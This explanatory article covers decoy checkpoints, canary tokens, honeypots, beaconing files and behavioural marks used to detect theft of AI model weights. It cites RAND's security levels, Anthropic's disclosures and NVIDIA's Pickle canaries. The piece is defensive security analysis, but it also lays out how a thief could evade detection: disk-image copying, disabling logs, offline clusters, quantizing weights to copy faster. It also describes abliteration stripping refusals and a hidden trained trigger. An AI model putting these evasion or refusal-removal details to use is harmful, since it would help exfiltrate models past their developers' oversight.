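# Decoy Model Files, Canary Tokens and Other Traps Against the Theft of AI Model Weights

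## What decoys are and where they could catch a weight thief

In computer security, a decoy is a fake file, account, key, machine or storage location that a defender plants so that its use reveals an intruder. A real file on a busy company network may be read thousands of times a day, and a thief's read looks much like the rest. Honest staff have no reason to touch a decoy, so even one read is worth investigating. In the 1980s, before the web, the astronomer Clifford Stoll invented a set of official-looking files to keep a hacker connected while he traced the call. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can now use decoys to protect the files that hold a trained model.

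### Weights, checkpoints and what a thief gains

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. The developer's software periodically saves the current weights to disk as a checkpoint, usually many large files and a small one that describes the model's structure. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a checkpoint takes up terabytes.

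Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model for far less than it cost to develop. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, compared the two costs. The developer pays for data, research and computing power, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

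The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, which run on the developer's servers. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its notes point to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

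A model's large size protects it less than it seems to. Models still perform decently when engineers round each weight to 4 bits, so RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will steal this smaller version. It also warns that in some designs even a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Smaller files take less time to copy, which leaves a defender who relies on an alarm less time to react.

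### The kinds of decoy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses "cyber deception" as an umbrella term that includes tripwires, honeypots and breadcrumbs, according to Greenberg's *Is Cyber Deception the Answer to National Cybersecurity?*

A tripwire only raises an alarm. The most common sort is the canary token, a small item such as a key, link or file that sends an alert when somebody uses or opens it. A canary key is a canary token that works as a login credential but gives access to nothing of value and reports every use. A decoy checkpoint, a set of files made to look like a valuable model's weights, is also a tripwire. Its alarm can come from the storage system's access log, which records who read which file and when, or from a beacon, a signal that a file causes a computer to send over the network when someone opens or loads it. The log only covers the developer's own storage,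 but a beacon may also work after the file has been stolen.

A honeypot is a fake system, such as a server with a login page and some directories, that an intruder can explore while defenders watch. Low-interaction honeypots imitate only a few responses, while high-interaction ones let the intruder run commands on a real or nearly real machine. A breadcrumb is a planted hint, such as a storage path in a configuration file, meant to lead an intruder to a decoy that raises an alarm. The breadcrumb need not raise one itself.

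Greenberg reports that the NCSC has identified two main uses for decoys: simple tripwires that warn of unauthorised access, and honeypots that gather intelligence about attackers. A developer guarding weights cares mostly about the warning, because learning a thief's habits does little good once the files are gone. The NCSC's deception work, which includes trials on UK networks, supports a programme called Active Cyber Defence 2.0. *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, by Whitehouse and Ellison, describes the aim of Active Cyber Defence as reducing harm from "commodity" attacks, the mass-market kind. Weight thieves are a different opponent, so although an AI developer can use the NCSC's terms, success against commodity attackers may not carry over.

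Canary tokens are different from the canary strings used in AI research, which help detect test questions in training data and don't alert anyone to an intruder. Creators of test sets, the collections of questions developers use to measure their models, often put a unique string of random characters in the files. A developer can search its training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the test.

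### An intrusion, step by step

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. A theft over the network tends to combine several of them. Attacks on company networks usually follow the sequence below, and there is no obvious reason why attacks on an AI developer's network would differ.

The intruder needs a foothold, one machine or account inside, which can be far from anything valuable. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Decoys help little at this stage. A company does not control its employees' home computers, and a honeypot that faces the internet attracts so much automated scanning that a visit to it is weak evidence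 of a weight thief.

The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely has access to the weights, so the intruder searches configuration files, scripts, saved passwords and chat histories for credentials to other systems. A canary key can raise an alarm at this stage, well before the intruder reaches a checkpoint, because an intruder often has to try a key to find out what it opens.

Once the intruder has working credentials, they move from machine to machine. A honeypot among the real servers can catch this, since no business process needs to connect to it. Some connections will still be innocent touches, meaning contact by staff, software or an internal AI agent with no hostile purpose. For example, the company's own vulnerability scanner tries every address it can reach, including the honeypot's.

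The thief next searches for the weights, which is when breadcrumbs, fake storage locations and decoy checkpoints could catch them. One of RAND's 38 routes is through additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, such as a checkpoint that a researcher copied to a spare server and forgot. RAND asked experts to score how likely a single operation would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only basic security. Stray copies scored 2 out of 5 for amateurs, 3 for crime syndicates and 5, meaning a better than 80 percent chance, for both classes of state operation. A fake stray copy therefore imitates something that capable thieves could expect to find and use. However, the scores are rounded expert opinion about real copies, and they don't measure how often a thief would fall for a fake one.

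Copying weights takes time, so an alarm is more useful the earlier it goes off. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a fully used connection of one gigabit per second, and an intruder who wants to avoid attention will go slower. The security team may have those hours to cut the connection if the intruder reads the decoy first, but a decoy in the next directory does nothing if the intruder goes to the real weights first. Slowing the transfer helps in either case. For its higher levels of security, RAND proposes hardware that caps all data leaving the weight store at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. A full copy would then take twenty years, so even a late alarm would leave time to stop it.

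After the theft, the files sit on a machine that the developer cannot see. Only a beacon or a recognisable mark in the files can still help, and a beacon works only if the thief opens the file on a computer with internet access. An alert at this stage cannot undo the theft, but if the thief took only the decoy, the developer has lost no real weights and has learned of the breach using only some disk space.

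Decoys work on thieves who have to search for the weights, and some have to search much more than others. An intruder doesn't have to touch a decoy at any step. Someone who has taken over the right engineer's account may already know the exact path to the weights and go straight there. A disloyal employee doesn't have to break in, can skip much of the search, and may have heard which servers are fake.

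### RAND's recommendation and its caveat

RAND's study explicitly recommends using decoys to protect weights. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough upper size of one operation | Level | New decoys at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
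| OC1: amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | none |
| OC2: professional opportunists | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | none |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money and more access) | SL3 | "effective honeypots" |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million | SL4 | "high-quality and heavily monitored honeypots" |
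| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | none beyond those of SL3 and SL4 |

RAND uses "honeypot" broadly, for any system or resource that attracts attackers and helps notify the security team of illegitimate access. At SL3, its example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone accesses the files. Because this is only an example, a developer that relied on canary keys might well meet the item too. RAND says most employees should neither know which honeypots are in use nor be able to review them. It recommends honeypots because no system is completely secure, and they improve the chance of detecting and responding to a breach before the harm is irreversible. Perhaps a better argument is its remark elsewhere in the study that most advanced intruders persist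 for years before anyone discovers them.

At SL4, RAND lists honeypots under investment in advanced security systems, alongside monitoring tools that most employees cannot see. RAND does not explain how these "high-quality" honeypots differ from the "effective" ones at SL3.

RAND ends the SL3 entry with a bracketed note that the use of honeypots is controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective". It does not say how many, who they are or what reasons they gave. The study draws on interviews with 32 people, including national-security personnel and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and RAND warns that a measure's inclusion does not mean that all of them supported it. The study's discussion of where the experts disagreed covers how many people should have access to the weights and whether to limit the rate of output, but does not cover honeypots. Both the recommendation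 and the doubt therefore rest on expert judgement rather than measurement.

The example also fits poorly with other measures on the list. By SL2 the company has to prevent uncontrolled copies of the weights or search its network for them regularly, and at SL3 it keeps weights in a few central locations where employees cannot make another copy. A company that follows these rules should have no poorly secured copy on a stray server, so an intruder who knows the rules may find one suspicious. The company's own searches may also set off the decoy's alarm. RAND does not discuss either problem. A developer could reduce both by making the decoy look like one of the approved locations and telling the few people who run the searches where it is.

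In July 2026, RAND published a report on protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five further levels for these insights and states that they build on the weight levels rather than replace them. A developer at the third insight level would therefore also have the third weight level in place, including its honeypots. The 2024 recommendation and its caveat still apply, and the detailed list of new measures adds no honeypots.

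At the fourth insight level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a related measure called "canary traps", which are slightly different versions of a sensitive document, such as a training recipe with altered settings, each traceable to the people who received it. If one version turns up outside, the developer can work out which person or team leaked it. The developer has to see the leaked material, so a canary trap won't catch a spy who keeps the recipe private. The choice of this kind of trap may reflect how insights differ from weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights are a single digital artifact, whereas an insight can be passed on in a short conversation. No access log records a conversation. A decoy checkpoint suits weights better, because a thief of weights has to read files.

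In the bracketed sentence, RAND does not name the opponents against whom honeypots fail, and how much its doubt matters depends on who they are. If crime syndicates touch decoys but state operators avoid them, decoys would justify their place at SL3 but add little at SL4, the level where RAND asks for better ones. If the developer misses real alarms among those set off by innocent touches, decoys would be of little use at any level. Their value therefore depends on whether an operator skilled enough to reach frontier weights would ever touch a fake copy, and whether anyone at the developer would act in time.

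## Fake checkpoints and fake storage locations

A decoy checkpoint is a set of fake model files with a rule that alerts the security team when anyone reads one of them. An intruder usually sees the files' names, sizes and dates first, and triggers the alert by opening a file. The file listing therefore has to be convincing, but the contents matter only after the alert. This favours the defender, because a believable listing is much easier to make than a believable frontier model.

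### Making a decoy checkpoint

The file sizes in a fake checkpoint have to match its description file, a small file that gives the number of layers and their widths, because anyone can use it to work out the number of weights and compare that with the total size. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 500 billion weights fills one terabyte. Their software splits a checkpoint that large into numbered parts, with 200 parts if each is 5 gigabytes, and an index often lists which part holds which layer. A checkpoint meant for resuming an interrupted training run also holds extra numbers that the training algorithm needs, and can be several times larger than the weights alone.

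The easiest way to get the layout right is to have the developer's own software write the decoy, as it would write any model. The description file should not be a copy of a real one, because the true layer counts would needlessly reveal part of the architecture. The developer can change the counts and generate files to match.

A decoy's name should suit its surroundings, since a folder called "secret frontier weights" would fool few people. *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI* (Cox, 2025) describes how Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, creates fake storage buckets, the containers in which cloud services keep files. Tracebit's staff write a fixed template for the bucket and check that it would not help an attacker get further access. A language model then looks at what else is in the customer's account, infers what the account seems to be for, and fills in details such as the bucket's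 name. It can also vary the decoys over time. Cox found that, for well-known customers, the model sometimes used product lines it had learned about in training and that appeared nowhere else in the account, so he recommends relying mostly on what the account contains. He gives no figures on how often intruders fall for these decoys, and his company sells them, but combining a fixed template with a flexible name seems sensible because the worst the language model can do is choose a bad name.

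Fake checkpoints need plausible dates, but cloud storage services usually stamp each file with its upload time and don't let the owner backdate it. If 20 checkpoints from a supposed three-month training run were all uploaded on one afternoon, they would look suspicious, or at least like copies of files kept elsewhere. The developer can plant the files early and let them age, or upload them during a real training run on the same schedule as the real checkpoints.

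A plausible history of reads is harder to arrange. Testing and serving software reads a real checkpoint many times, and an intruder who can see when a file was last opened may wonder why nobody has touched an important model. The developer could schedule routine reads of the decoy, but the alarm rule would need an exception for them, and an intruder who took over the exempt account could read the decoy without triggering the alarm. It seems better to present the decoy as a file that would normally go unread for long periods, such as a backup or a checkpoint from an abandoned run. The developer can read it a few times in its first week, before switching the alarm on, and then leave it alone.

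Breadcrumbs are planted clues that lead an intruder to the decoy. A developer might leave the decoy's path in an old launch script, in the command history of a shared server, or in a note about moving files before a deadline. But staff also read these, as do internal AI agents that search the code for examples. If the script still runs, it could even load the decoy into a real experiment and waste days of a researcher's work. The command history of a retired account is a better place for the path, because an intruder might search it but a colleague has little reason to.

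A fake storage location does not need to contain any files. The developer can create a bucket with a promising name and deny everyone access, and the storage service can still record each denied request. Since intruders cannot inspect the contents, the developer does not have to make convincing fake files. However, a locked bucket delays an intruder only briefly, whereas a terabyte of readable files may keep them busy for hours.

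### Choosing the contents

If the decoy does contain files, the developer has to choose what to put in them. Storing a terabyte costs tens of dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, whatever the files contain, so the options differ mainly in how long they would convince a thief and what the thief would gain by taking them.

| Contents | Realism | Cost beyond storage | Harm if a thief takes them |
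|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | good until the thief runs the model | very low | none |
| Old or weak model | produces sensible text, but too little skill for a frontier model | low if the model already exists | the thief gains a working model |
| Damaged copy of real weights | close to real until the thief runs it | staff must handle another real copy | severe if the thief can repair it |
| Encrypted data | very good without the key | very low | none |

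The random numbers in a fake checkpoint need to resemble trained weights, which are mostly close to zero. If random bits are read in one of the usual two-byte formats, about half the values have a magnitude of 2 or more, so the developer can instead draw the numbers from a bell curve with a suitable spread. A thief who runs the model gets gibberish, but by then they have read every file and set off the alarm.

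An old model produces real sentences, so a thief may take longer to recognise it as a decoy. However, the thief also gains a usable model and perhaps private text that it memorised in training. A model that the developer has already published avoids these harms, but the thief can compare it with the public copy. Older models also tend to be too small to pass as a frontier model. A checkpoint from the first hours of a large training run would be the right size and almost useless to the thief, but it would still reveal the architecture.

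Using a damaged copy of the real weights as a decoy is the most dangerous choice. If the developer only shuffles the weights, a thief may be able to restore their order. Small random changes may hurt the model's performance no more than rounding the weights to 4 bits does, and a thief could repair some of the remaining damage with further training. If the developer replaces half the layers, the thief still gets the other half. Damage heavy enough to be safe removes most of the realism that real weights were meant to provide, so it's hard to see when this would be the best option.

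Encrypted files are easier to imitate than readable ones because good encryption makes data look random to anyone without the key. A developer can therefore make a fake encrypted checkpoint from random bytes, using the names, sizes and any unencrypted header that real encrypted files have. The developer does not need to imitate a trained model, and a thief cannot test what is inside.

However, encrypted files don't fit everywhere. Cloud services usually encrypt what they store and decrypt it automatically for any account with permission, so an intruder with the right account sees the real weights in readable form. An encrypted file beside them would stand out, although an encrypted backup would look ordinary. The thief may also ignore a file they can't use, or look for its key. The developer can plant a matching fake key in the key management system and watch for requests to use it, which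 gives a second chance to detect the intruder.

If the developer only wants to be warned that someone has read the fake checkpoint, random or encrypted bytes are probably enough, because the log records a read whatever the file contains. More convincing contents are mainly useful for wasting the thief's time. They matter more when the developer also wants the stolen file to send a signal when somebody loads it.

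### How a read becomes an alarm

When an intruder requests a file, the storage service checks whether the account has permission and records the account, the network address, the file's path, the time and the result. Many cloud services record reads of individual files only if the customer turns this on, so the developer must first check that it is on. A central system collects the records and compares each path with a list of decoys. If a path matches, the system alerts whoever is on duty, who asks the account's owner whether they made the request. If they didn't, the person on duty disables the account or disconnects the machine from the network.

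According to NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, access to AI models was detected in the same ways as access to other sensitive data. In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published plans to store its main security logs centrally, analyse them partly by machine, and prepare standard responses to alerts. It now aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Fuller records would leave fewer places where someone could read a decoy unnoticed.

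A thief can sometimes avoid being logged without knowing that the decoy is there. Copying an image of a whole disk involves reading raw blocks of data, so a log of access to individual files may not record the copying. An intruder with an administrator's account may also be able to switch the log off. The developer can reduce that second risk by keeping the log under separate control and raising an alert if records stop arriving.

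The list of decoy paths also needs protection, because anyone who reads it knows what to avoid. Good engineering habits make this harder. Anthropic, for example, planned to require engineers to define all new production infrastructure in code, with the security team reviewing changes. A decoy bucket created outside such a process would lack the records that every real bucket has. If the security team creates it through the normal process, engineers who can read the code may find it, and so may an intruder who has taken over one of their accounts.

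### Whether the alarm comes in time

Copying time is the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The developer can stop the theft before the copy is complete if

head start + copying time > log delay + response time.

The head start is the time between the intruder's first read of the decoy and the moment they start copying the real weights. It's negative if they find the real weights first.

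The log delay can be a few minutes or several hours, depending on the service and the kind of log. The response time depends on who is awake. Suppose that on a good day the record arrives in 5 minutes and a person acts within another 30, and that on a bad night the delay and response together take 4 hours. If the intruder reads the decoy and immediately starts copying the real weights, they will have taken the following share of one terabyte by the time someone acts.

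| Speed of the connection | Time for a full copy | Share gone after 35 minutes | Share gone after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | all | all |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 26 percent | all |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3 percent | 18 percent |

At the highest speed, a person cannot react quickly enough without a head start. At 1 gigabit a second, the quick team stops the copy after about a quarter of the terabyte has been taken, which RAND warned could be enough to be dangerous with some model designs. If the thief first rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4, the terabyte shrinks to 250 gigabytes. Copying that takes 33 minutes at the same speed, so the copy finishes two minutes before the quick team can stop it. However, the rounding takes time and computing power on the developer's machines and may give the thief away.

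The best argument for full-size decoys is that copying them delays the thief. If the thief copies a one-terabyte decoy first over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, the developer gains 2.2 hours. If the thief copies the decoy and the real weights together, the real weights take longer to copy because the two share the connection. An intruder who opens only the decoy's description file still sets off the alarm, but loses perhaps a minute.

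The developer could also have the rule cut off the account automatically. At 10 gigabits a second and with a log delay of 5 minutes, the thief would already have copied 38 percent of the terabyte, but the cutoff would still come sooner than any human response. However, innocent access to a decoy could then lock out a colleague or stop a training run. Blocking only large outgoing transfers from the suspicious account would be a reasonable compromise.

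Slowing the connection helps more than speeding up the response. In May 2025 Anthropic reported early limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, which it described as more unusual and experimental than its other controls. It expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. By the sums above, if the team needs two hours from the first read of the decoy to cutting the connection, and wants to lose less than a quarter of a terabyte, the limit has to be below about 280 megabits a second. For a version rounded to 4 bits, it has to be below about 70.

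### The intruder who already knows the path

These decoys work only if the intruder opens them. Suppose a store holds ten checkpoints, two of them decoys, and an intruder opens three at random to find the right one. The chance that they open at least one decoy is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or 53 percent. The chance is zero if they already have the path to the right checkpoint and go straight to it.

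A program that serves a model to customers has to load the weights when it starts, and a training job has to know where to save its checkpoints, so their configuration usually contains the path to the real files or the means to get it. An intruder who breaks into a machine running either one can read the configuration and go straight to those files. If they control a serving machine completely, they may be able to copy the weights from its memory without accessing the storage system.

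Serving a model widely also creates more places where this can happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models that customers can reach through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as the company's own. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include audit logs, penetration tests and access approval, but not decoys.

A developer could put decoy paths into the configuration, perhaps as a backup source for the weights. This might catch a careless intruder, but anyone who controls the machine can check which files the program opened. Also, if the main source fails, the program will load the decoy and try to serve customers using random numbers as weights.

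Other measures work better against this intruder. Anthropic (2023) committed that, at its next level of security, access to weights would go through managed interfaces rather than downloads. RAND also notes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights. An intruder who knows the configuration gains much less if it leads only to an interface that does not release whole files.

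The developer can also set an alarm on the real weight files. Only certain programs should load the weights, at fairly predictable times, so a rule can flag any other read. This rule will produce more false alarms than a decoy, because the real files have legitimate users. Approval requirements make suspicious reads easier to identify. By May 2025, Anthropic employees who needed access to weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expired after a limited time. A read from an employee's account without such permission is suspicious even if the file is genuine.

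No one knows how many weight thieves would get onto a serving machine rather than another part of the network, but a developer should assume that the more skilled ones will try to reach one.

### A stray copy where none should exist

An intruder who does have to search may distrust weights that are easy to find where strict storage rules should prevent that. RAND's Level 3 has this conflict between strict storage and decoys, as did Anthropic's 2023 policy, which limited storage of weights to approved, restricted systems and also called for honeypots. Anthropic's October 2024 list of plans, which any intruder can read, included both giving researchers tools without direct access to weights and planting fake weights.

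A stray copy looks odder the better a company keeps its own rules, and few companies keep them perfectly. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its ongoing work. An intruder who knows large companies will expect some exceptions, so a believable stray copy should have a reason to exist. It might be a copy rounded to 4 bits that an engineer made for a test on cheaper machines, or files waiting to be moved to a new data centre.

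A developer that regularly searches its network for stray checkpoints should find and remove them, so an old fake checkpoint looks as if somebody is protecting it. A new one needs a recent reason to exist, which means the developer has to keep inventing reasons. Tracebit's method of changing decoys over time would help with names, but someone still has to check that each new story fits what the company is doing at the time.

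A decoy inside an approved store looks less out of place, but it needs the same access controls as the real checkpoints next to it. If the real models require a second person's approval and the decoy does not, an intruder can tell which one is fake. With matching controls, a request for access to the decoy can trigger the alarm, since nobody works on that model or should ask for it. Backup and clean-up software will read or list everything in the store, though, so the alert rule needs more exceptions than it would for a decoy kept elsewhere. An intruder who reaches the decoy is also one folder away from the real weights, which leaves defenders little time to respond.

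A developer with strict storage rules should probably put most of its decoys inside the approved stores, and place stray decoys only where it can explain why a copy would be there. Stray decoys are more convincing at a company with messy storage, but that company would do better to find its real stray copies first.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has publicly mentioned decoys since September 2023, when the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for "effective honeypots" at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy sets out the protections Anthropic promises for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic based its list of security measures on RAND's then-unpublished study, so the commitment and RAND's recommendation are not independent judgements that honeypots work.

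Anthropic's plans of October 2024 were more specific. The company intended to install honeypots, "including fake model weights", for "high precision detection of unauthorized system access" and to learn about attackers' tactics. High precision means that most alarms are real, but Anthropic gave no figures. The plans were not binding. Anthropic wrote that many of the listed measures were already in place but did not say which.

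Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), monitoring at ASL-3 includes "laying traps for potential attackers". The company put the standard into effect in the same month, with more than 100 new controls, and listed "deception technology such as honeypots" as a way to help identify threats. That passage doesn't mention fake weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has deployed fake checkpoints or whether anyone has touched one.

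Some vagueness is reasonable. Anthropic removes details from its published security goals, partly to avoid informing attackers, and shares the full version with all full-time employees. RAND advises that most employees should not know which honeypots are in use, so if Anthropic follows that advice, the full version should not identify them either.

The ASL-3 standard is also meant to protect against only criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Those insiders are among the people most likely to know the real path.

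## Files that report or betray themselves after theft

Once a thief has copied a fake checkpoint to another machine, the developer's access log shows nothing more. Later evidence can come from a beacon that runs when the thief opens a file, an AI service that recognises text the thief submits, or the behaviour of a stolen model that the thief offers to the public.

A beacon is less dependable than an access log because the thief controls the computer it runs on.

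### Beaconing documents

A beaconing document contains a link that a program follows automatically. For example, a report might include an invisible image stored on the defender's web server. When someone opens the report, the word processor requests the image, and the server records the time and network address of the request. If every copy has its own image address, the defender also learns which copy the thief took.

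In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) attribute documents that send a signal after theft to a 2009 paper by Bowen and colleagues. They note that the signal fails when the thief works offline, uses an anonymising network, or passes the document through a service that strips out active content. A request sent through an anonymising network may still arrive, but its address reveals little about the thief.

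Adding a beaconing document to a decoy checkpoint could be useful. A thief may load the weights on an isolated cluster of AI chips but open a PDF of test results on an ordinary office computer, which probably has internet access. This is only a guess about how weight thieves work, but adding the document takes almost no effort.

### Canary models

A developer can also put the beacon in the model file. Many AI programs save models with Pickle, a standard way of storing objects in the Python programming language. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the program saved, and these instructions can call functions. Loading the file can therefore run any code that its author put in. Security teams usually worry about this, since an attacker can hide malicious code in a model and wait for someone to download it. NVIDIA uses the same weakness against thieves, as follows:

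1. The developer asks Thinkst Canary, a commercial decoy service, for a unique network name, and attaches a note that says where the decoy will be.
2. A script adds a small piece of code to the model file. The code runs when a program loads the file, and the model otherwise works as before.
3. The developer puts the file somewhere that authorised users are unlikely to go, such as a private storage bucket.
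4. A thief copies the file and loads it. The added code asks for the internet address that belongs to the unique name, much as a browser does before it opens a website.
5. The request travels through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to a server that Thinkst runs. Thinkst then alerts the developer.

Nobody has looked up the name before, so no DNS server along the way has a stored answer, and the first request has to reach Thinkst. A lookup may also get through where a web request would not, because some networks block direct connections to the internet but still forward DNS lookups.

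The alert shows the developer which file the thief loaded and when. It gives only a rough location, because Thinkst usually sees the address of the DNS server that passed on the request, and that server may belong to an internet provider or a large public service. The alert is also slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because someone who found the domain name in the file and looked it up by hand would trigger it without loading anything. NVIDIA suggests that the added code could also collect details about the machine, which would help identify the thief but is legally riskier.

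The beacon's alert comes after the theft, perhaps long after. If a thief copies the decoy in March and loads it in May, the developer gets no alert until May, and the thief may have taken the real weights in March as well. Investigators can still learn from the alert which store the thief reached, and the alert may even arrive while the intruder is still in the network.

NVIDIA calls this initial research, prototyped with help from a military cadet, and gives no figures on how often thieves have loaded such files. The published example alters a model from scikit-learn, a library for fairly small statistical models. The same method would work on a much larger Pickle file, but frontier developers have good reasons to avoid Pickle.

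### Formats and machines that send nothing

The safetensors format rules out this kind of beacon because the file contains no instructions to run, so the developer has nowhere to put a call to the network. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. It would treat a web address in the header as text and never look it up.

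NVIDIA prefers formats like safetensors and offers canary models to organisations that still support Pickle. A developer that keeps its real checkpoints in safetensors would have to plant a decoy in a less secure format, which might look odd to an intruder. PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, has made Pickle beacons less reliable. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it blocks unknown functions in Pickle files by default. A thief who loads a canary model with the default settings gets an error message, and the beacon doesn't run.

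The developer could instead hide the beacon in the software that comes with the weights. A thief cannot run a frontier model without code that matches its architecture, and may steal the developer's own code along with the checkpoint. If that code contains the lookup, the weights can be in any format. The thief can read the code before running it, but a developer's internal tools often contact logging servers, so one more server name may not stand out.

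On a machine without network access, the code runs but the lookup fails, and the developer receives nothing. A thief may isolate the machine on purpose, and state operators have good reason to do so. Even without that intent, running a terabyte-sized model takes a fairly large computing cluster, and many clusters block outside connections as a routine precaution, so a thief could defeat the beacon without suspecting it exists.

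### Text that an AI service can recognise

Raz and colleagues at New York University designed a canary that does not have to contact anyone. They hide an identifier in the text of a document. An AI service checks incoming text for such identifiers before passing it to its model, and can block the request and raise an alert if it finds one. The scheme relies on thieves using AI services to sort and interpret what they have stolen, as some recent malware does.

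The identifier is a 128-bit code that the owner calculates from the file's name and a secret key. Three of the hiding methods work on existing documents: replacing ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserting characters with no width, and swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. In the fourth method, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes a new document whose word choices encode the identifier. The AI service recovers the identifier by running the same model over the text.

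Raz and colleagues then processed the documents in several ways, using 100 documents for each combination, and counted how many still contained a readable identifier. The existing documents carried all three character-based marks, while the generated ones combined the word choices with zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters.

| Processing before the text reaches the AI service | Existing documents | Generated documents |
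|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine cleaning of unusual characters | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden and look-alike characters | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

Processing a document nearly always left the identifier hidden by a given method either intact or completely destroyed. Repeating the identifier with the same method therefore adds little. Combining methods can help, but some combinations make recovery worse. When the researchers added altered spaces to the generated documents, recovery after deliberate removal fell from 97 percent to zero, because deleting those spaces scrambled the text that GPT-2 had to decode.

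False alarms are much less of a problem. The researchers found none in 800 checks of unmarked documents, and they calculate a chance of about 3 in 10^32 that a random code would match one of ten million registered identifiers.

They also tested the scheme against ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The malware used a language model to choose files and judge their value. The simulated company share held 288 files, two of them canaries. Some canaries had tempting names, such as one suggesting that the file contained the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. The attack finished in about three minutes without the defence. When the defence was active, the filter stopped the attack after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in another, before the malware had encrypted anything. Each version of the attack ran only once, so the results can't be used to estimate how often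 a thief would pick a canary.

The method is of limited use against weight theft because it marks only text. Raz and colleagues exclude binary files, so a checkpoint cannot carry the identifier. A developer could put marked notes beside a decoy checkpoint, perhaps explaining how to load a model of unusual design, and hope that the thief asks an AI service to explain them. Notes in ordinary prose suit this better than configuration files, because a Cyrillic letter in a setting's name changes the name and may stop the software from working.

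Unlike other companies, an AI developer can check requests to its own service for its canaries without anyone else's help. To cover other services, it needs their operators to run the filter too. The filter also has to process real requests quickly. Checking for hidden characters took less than a millisecond per request, while decoding GPT-2's word choices took about a fifth of a second, which could add up for a service with many users.

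A thief can avoid all of this by running a language model locally. Raz and colleagues argue that this slows the thief down and leaves traces, such as large model files and unusual chip use. That argument is reasonable for malware inside a victim's network, but a weight thief can copy the notes and analyse them on machines the developer doesn't monitor. Someone who plans to run a stolen frontier model also needs enough computing power for it, so they could easily run a smaller model to read the notes.

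### Marks in a model's behaviour

A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious chatbot appears online, the developer can ask it the question and check for that answer. Suppose there are five secret questions, and an unrelated model would give each expected answer one time in a hundred. If the answers are independent, it would give all five once in ten billion attempts.

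The mark only works if the thief lets outsiders use the model and the developer finds it. An intelligence service that keeps the model to itself would never expose the mark. A decoy full of random numbers cannot carry a mark, because the mark needs a working model. An old or weak model could carry one, but few thieves would build a public service on it. The mark would probably be more useful in the real weights, where it could help to show that someone else's product is a stolen copy. Different marks in the copies at different data centres might also reveal which copy leaked. If the thief publishes the weight files, the developer needs no mark, because it can compare the numbers with its own.

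A thief may change the model before using it, which could remove the mark. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) offers some evidence on this, though it studies open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, rather than stolen ones. People often edit these models with abliteration, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity linked to refusing dangerous requests and removes it from the weights. The edited model refuses far less but keeps most of its abilities.

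In one experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, to produce a harmless marker in response to certain prompts. After ordinary training, the model produced the marker in 78 percent of responses before abliteration and 0.14 percent afterwards. When he simulated abliteration during training, it produced the marker in 0.55 percent of responses before abliteration and 99.98 percent afterwards.

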